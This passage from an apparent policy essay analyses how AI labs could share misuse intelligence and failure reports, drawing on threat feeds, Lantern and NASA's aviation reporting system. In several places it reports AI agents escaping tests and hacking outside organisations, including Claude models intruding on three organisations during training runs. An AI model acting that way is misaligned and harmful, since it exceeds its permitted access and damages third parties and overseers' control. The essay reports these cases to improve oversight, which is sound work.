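Hoefer points out that legal liability can discourage companies from writing better reports. A candid report describes what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards were inadequate. Other developers need this information to prevent a repeat, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it to show that the company was negligent. A company that expects a lawsuit has reason to report late, write as little as possible and let its lawyers edit the report.

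The risk is real. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, Alabama's has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general have made inquiries. OpenAI limited the outside investigation in ways that kept it from addressing the questions these officials would probably ask, such as what the company knew and when. Those limits are consistent with a fear of liability, though a company might also want to avoid embarrassment or protect trade secrets.

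The state laws offer only partial protection. They exempt incident reports from public records requests, but New York's office must consider passing reports to the state attorney general, who can sue developers that break the law. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, notes that private parties can't sue over violations of the RAISE Act. Victims can still sue on other grounds, though, and neither state's law forbids using a report as evidence. A developer worried about a large claim might see a fine of at most $1 million for failing to report as the smaller risk.

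GovAI proposes testing safe harbours, which protect a company from some consequences if it reports early and candidly. American aviation has used a limited version for decades. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to a NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and the regulator can still act on evidence it obtains elsewhere.

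A similar rule for AI could bar regulators from using a promptly filed incident report as evidence to penalize the company that filed it, while leaving them free to use the company's logs and emails. Victims could keep their right to compensation. A company that hid an incident or left out important facts would lose the protection. Without such conditions, a developer could run a careless test, report the damage the next day and escape any penalty.

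Liability may, however, be a smaller obstacle than companies suggest. Fischer and Presta think developers mostly aren't responsible when their agents break out and hack someone, because the main American computer crime law requires proof of intent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents in 2026 without a safe harbour. OpenAI said the Medicare delay was because it wanted to finish its investigation, and legal protection wouldn't necessarily have changed that. Protection under the 2015 information-sharing Act didn't bring many contributors to AIS either.

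A safe harbour would probably improve the content of reports more than it would increase their number. The companies have admitted some failures, especially when a victim or a journalist already knew about them. They have been less willing to let outsiders examine their decisions. GovAI has proposed testing safe harbours before adopting them widely, which would show whether legal protection makes companies more open to that scrutiny.

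### A fusion centre and a line to China

Two other ideas would combine reports or send them further. One is an AI threat fusion centre. In the United States, fusion centres are offices where analysts from different agencies pool their information. One for AI could match a developer's report of suspicious agent activity with a victim's report of a break-in, if both reached it with enough detail. The developer would need to report the dates and the systems its agents contacted, which the state forms don't specifically request.

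The other is a notification mechanism that the United States has offered China. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power company or government network in the other, the victim could easily mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack by a foreign state. A quick message might prevent retaliation. But a government can send that message only once it knows what happened, and it would usually have to learn that from the developer. If the developer took as long as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, the other country would wait three months for an explanation.

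## Which failures would recur with AI, and which would not

Exchanges of misuse intelligence will probably have most of the problems researchers measured in threat feeds, because AI labs also hold partial lists of people trying to hide. Failure reports will have some of the same problems, often for different reasons.

The table gives the chance that each failure will occur in exchanges between large AI developers by the end of 2028. The percentages are rough judgements, not calculations. Two labs rarely report the same event, so failure reports "match" if they describe the same kind of failure.

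| Failure | It would recur if | Misuse intelligence | Failure reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low coverage | The labs' pooled records miss more than half of all serious cases | 85% | 80% |
| Low overlap | Less than a tenth of one lab's records match another's | 75% | 25% |
| Delay | Other labs typically learn of a case more than a month after it begins | 80% | 85% |
| False alarms | More than a quarter of reports are wrong | 50% | 15% |
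| Missing context | Most reports leave out something that recipients need | 60% | 75% |
| Few contributors | Fewer than half of the members contribute in a year | 25% | 70% |
| Dependence on one contributor | One member supplies more than half of the reports | 65% | 60% |
| Unclear labels | Members often classify the same case differently | 85% | 90% |

Checking most of these predictions would require figures that the exchanges don't publish yet.

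### Is cybersecurity the wrong comparison?

An AI developer could reasonably object that findings from 47 threat feeds apply poorly to an exchange among six labs. AIS had up to 304 participants, while the Frontier Model Forum has few enough members that they could agree on a vocabulary in a few meetings and phone each other about an unclear report. A lab can also log what people ask its models and what the models do, whereas a firewall records only the traffic that reaches one network. A description of how an agent escaped from a test also stays useful much longer than an attacker's IP address, which can be reassigned to a harmless user.

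Other differences make sharing harder. AI labs are direct rivals with trade secrets to protect. Liability is also a bigger worry, because a lab that reports a break-in by its own agent is describing a fault in its product, while a bank that reports a break-in is describing someone else's crime. Few companies would volunteer for the questions Anthropic faced after it disclosed that Claude models had hacked three organisations. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office in Congress asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs, and whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training runs.

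*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more optimistic, arguing that much of this information should be less sensitive than data on cyber incidents and that engineers can work out how to anonymise it. But with only six labs, a detail such as the test an agent was taking could identify the company even after names are removed.

The objection is right mainly about failure reports, which have no hidden attacker, so the cybersecurity findings apply less well to them. The findings should apply fairly well to misuse intelligence, because six labs that each see only their own users still have the problem that the 47 feeds had. Lantern, for account signals, and the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, for failure reports, are existing exchanges closer to what the labs need.

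### Lantern's account signals

Technology companies have used Lantern, which is run by an industry group called the Tech Coalition, since 2023 to warn each other about child sexual exploitation. According to the group's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, a company that finds abuse on its platform can share a "signal", such as a web address, an image's hash or details of an account. The company must attach at least one tag from a common list. Recipients have to investigate on their own platforms before they act, and Lantern doesn't support automatic bans.

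A far larger share of members contribute to Lantern than did to AIS. In 2025, 15 of Lantern's 31 members (48%) shared signals, up from 8 members the year before. About 4% of AIS participants contributed in 2018. Lantern's members sign a legal agreement and commit to contributing regularly, though they can also meet that commitment by giving feedback or reporting results.

Lantern's members shared 983,602 signals in 2025, but only 6,941 (0.7%) were account details. The rest were web addresses, hashes, keywords and AI prompts. AI labs would mostly want account details from each other, so Lantern's total is a poor guide to how much they could expect to receive.

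Members reported that signals had led them to act against 31,504 accounts in 2025 (the same document also gives the figure as 31,485). The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* gives 102,082 for 2024. The number fell by 69% even though members shared more signals and more members reported results.

Reporting results is voluntary, and the Tech Coalition warns that year-to-year changes partly reflect how companies track results. But it also mentions a decline in account details, and it wants members to focus on recent events because some signals concern activity that recipients have already dealt with. Delay therefore seems to be a problem even among committed members.

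Lantern doesn't publish an error rate or the number of signals from each company. BSR, which assessed the programme's effects on human rights, warned that more openness could help abusers manipulate the system and expose members to legal scrutiny. AI labs also have less reason to cooperate than Lantern's members do, because a lab may win customers if a rival's model turns out to be unsafe, while no company benefits from child abuse on another's platform.

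### Aviation's failure reports

In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning those at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

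AI developers are in a similar position. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks incident sharing second in importance, describes lessons about AI failures as "currently learned in isolation".

The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has accepted reports since April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration asked NASA to run it because pilots might not trust an agency that could also punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from a pilots' association. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a pilot's report:

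1. Two analysts screen it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send an anonymous alert to an organisation that could fix it.
2. The analysts combine it with any other reports of the same event and decide whether it needs a closer look.
3. If it does, an analyst classifies the event using a standard set of terms, and may phone the pilot to clarify something.
4. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the pilot and destroys the original. The anonymous version can then go into a public database.

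ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. By the end of 2023, its analysts had sent 7,436 alerts from 2,068,784 reports, or one for every 278 reports. An AI exchange that accepted near misses would need experts to sort its reports in the same way.

NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, and it calls the number of accidents the programme has prevented "unknowable". The number of reports doesn't measure danger either. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because airlines flew much less during the pandemic.

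Some features of ASRS would be hard to copy. Its reports come from individuals, and there are so many pilots that an anonymous report could be from almost anyone. A pilot also usually notices a near miss, while a lab may not. Anthropic found its three intrusions only by reviewing about 141,000 test runs, and neither the company nor the victims had noticed them at the time, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*.

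*Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal to add two other features of aviation to the EU's AI rules, the separation of reporting from liability and the use of independent investigators. It warns that companies tend to suppress reports, or regulators to politicise them, when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate from one another.

### Coverage and overlap

Threat feeds have low coverage because attackers hide and each defender sees only part of what they do. AI labs have better logs than most defenders, but they can't always recognise an attacker, because a request to scan a network for vulnerabilities may also come from the network's owner. Labs also have no logs from models that people download and run on their own computers.

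Published cases don't show how much misuse the labs miss. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable it has found rather than as typical misuse.

Two labs could estimate their coverage with the fish-counting method. Suppose lab A has flagged 1,000 malicious actors, lab B has flagged 800, and 40 are on both lists:

estimated total = (1,000 × 800) / 40 = 20,000

joint coverage = (1,000 + 800 − 40) / 20,000 = 8.8%

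*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a study of deaths in Gaza, gives four assumptions behind estimates of population size from two lists: the population doesn't change between counts, everyone is equally likely to be counted, being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other, and nobody makes matching mistakes. Labs would probably violate all four. Matching usually has to be perfect to rule out bias, according to *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019).

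The labs would get the same estimate of 20,000 in each of these situations:

| What is really happening | Actual number of actors | Actual joint coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | 20,000 | 8.8% |
| The labs recognise only half of their matches | 10,000 | 17.2% |
| Most actors use only one lab's models | 8,000 | 22% |
| Fifty of the actors are very easy to catch | 34,000 | 5.2% |

In the second row, the labs really have 80 actors in common, but 40 of them used different names and email addresses at each lab.

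In the third row, 5,000 malicious actors use lab A's models and 4,000 use lab B's, including 1,000 who use both. Each lab catches 20% of the actors on its own models, so their lists contain 1,000 and 800 actors. The number on both lists is 20% × 20% × 1,000 = 40. The standard calculation therefore suggests that the labs catch a twentieth of these actors, when they actually catch a fifth.

In the last row, each lab catches 60% of the 50 careless actors, so 18 of them are on both lists. That leaves 22 matches between the 970 other actors on one list and the 770 on the other, which implies a total of 33,950 other actors.

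The labs couldn't tell from their lists which row was true. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) quotes a warning that the relationship between the counted and the uncounted "can neither be learned from data nor tested". Statisticians have argued about the method's assumptions for nearly two centuries. Labs could at least count their matches before they exchange any tips, because a tip can create a match. They could also compare their lists with an outside source, such as AI accounts found on computers that police have seized.

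Overlap between labs will probably be low, both for the reasons in the second and third rows and because each lab misses many actors. Distillation may be an exception, since a copier who splits requests among several labs will leave traces at each.

Reports will cover a small share of AI failures because labs find many failures only when they look for them or when somebody complains, and victims don't always notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

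However, the cause of low overlap is mostly absent for AI failure reports. Labs train similar models in similar ways, so the same kinds of failure happen at several of them. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. High overlap is useful because one lab's lesson is likely to apply to the others.

### Delay

Warnings about cyberattacks arrive late mainly because defenders take a long time to notice a threat or to decide to share it. Both causes also apply to intelligence about AI misuse. A careful attacker can look like an ordinary customer for weeks, and an AI company's lawyers may then want to review anything that goes to a competitor. The attacker may have opened new accounts by the time the warning is sent.

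Reports of AI failures will probably be as slow as reports of cyber threats. The earliest of Anthropic's three intrusions dates to April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, but the company didn't find them until late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check. More disclosures like OpenAI's would shorten the delay.

Delay also does less harm to failure reports than to threat indicators. A warning sent four weeks after the first airline's near miss would still have reached TWA's pilots two weeks before the crash. Lessons from AI failures expire sooner than aviation lessons because labs replace their models often, but most should stay useful for longer than an IP address does.

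The Frontier Model Forum warns that short reporting deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have finished their analysis by then. Labs could avoid this by sending a brief warning first and the cause later. The European Commission's reporting template works roughly this way. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it leaves the definitive root cause to a final report.

### False alarms

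AI accounts usually have one owner, so shared intelligence about misuse mostly avoids the problem blocklists have with shared and reassigned IP addresses. A criminal can still hijack an account and get its owner banned. Serious misuse is also rare, so even a good detector flags mostly innocent people.

Suppose a lab has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers. Its detector catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

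attackers flagged = 100 × 90% = 90

innocent users flagged = 999,900 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000

share of flags that are right = 90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

With only 10 attackers among the million accounts, fewer than 1% of the flags would be right. This matters for the worst kinds of misuse, such as seeking help with a biological weapon, because they are probably also the rarest.

Human review makes the list much more accurate. If investigators keep 90% of the real attackers on it and clear 95% of the innocent users, that leaves 81 attackers and 50 innocent users, so about 62% of the remaining flags are correct. A match with another lab's list would be weaker evidence than it seems, because a professional security tester could set off both labs' detectors.

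The table puts the chance of frequent false alarms at only 50% because labs will probably share cases that their investigators have reviewed. Lantern's rule that recipients must investigate before acting would protect some of the innocent people who remain on the list.

Few failure reports will be plainly wrong, because a lab can check its own logs before reporting. Trivial reports are a bigger risk, especially if a law requires labs to report every near miss.

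### Context and labels

Threat data often lacks context because the sender has to write it while the recipient gets most of the benefit, and because senders fear revealing too much. AI labs' records provide more context than firewall logs, since a user's requests often show what the user is trying to do. Labs will still withhold much of this material because of privacy law and trade secrets.

Context can make shared signals more useful. Through the Lantern signal-sharing programme, Meta shared signals about a child abuse network with Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, and Block found 18 connected accounts. According to the Tech Coalition, the payments involved would have been difficult to recognise without Meta's explanation.

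Missing context will probably be a worse problem in failure reports, because a full account of what went wrong is also evidence against the company that writes it. The state laws also require only a short statement. ASRS analysts can phone a pilot when a report is missing something, and an AI exchange could do the same with labs' engineers if it had its own analysts and the engineers had permission to talk to them.

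Labels in threat data are unclear because organisations choose their own terms, and AI labs already choose their own terms for attackers. For AI failures, people don't even agree on what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes near misses, while the OECD and EU definitions are based on harm that has already happened.

Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. If an agent makes the same mistake for 500 customers, one lab might report one incident and another 500. Agreeing on categories would help only for a while. They point out that a classification based on technology that predates today's language models would now put most incidents under "other".

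ASRS has less of this problem because NASA's own analysts classify the events. AI labs could have a neutral group classify their reports, but they would have to trust that group with details they currently keep from each other.

### Contributors

AIS had few contributors because contributing took work and members received the same data whether or not they did it. Contributing takes work for the Forum's members too, but each joined with a stated intention to contribute, and in a group of six the others may notice who never does. Judging by Lantern, a vetted group can get about half of its members to share. So most of the six labs will probably contribute some misuse intelligence each year.

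One lab could still supply most of what the labs share, because some have far more users and investigators than others. Contributions to Lantern are uneven, at least by industry. Social media companies supplied 1,208 of its 1,215 signals about sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) in 2025, and all 5,641 of its signals about AI-generated or AI-altered material.

Fewer organizations will contribute failure reports, because these can bring lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity. A lab that publishes 19 cases of misbehaving agents also looks more dangerous than one that hasn't checked its logs. Banks, hospitals and other companies that use agents have even less reason to report what went wrong.

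Some proposals would bring in more companies. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the Open Secure AI Alliance's plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. A larger group might have more contributors but get less context from each. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that insurers could lead an exchange, but acknowledges that they have usually kept such data to themselves when it might help them price better than competitors.

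An exchange could also accept failure reports from individual engineers, as ASRS does from pilots. There is perhaps a 25% chance that the United States will have such a channel, run by a body that can't punish anyone, by the end of 2028. Engineers would need protection from their employers as well as from regulators, because only a few of them may know about a particular failure, and their employer could probably guess who reported it.
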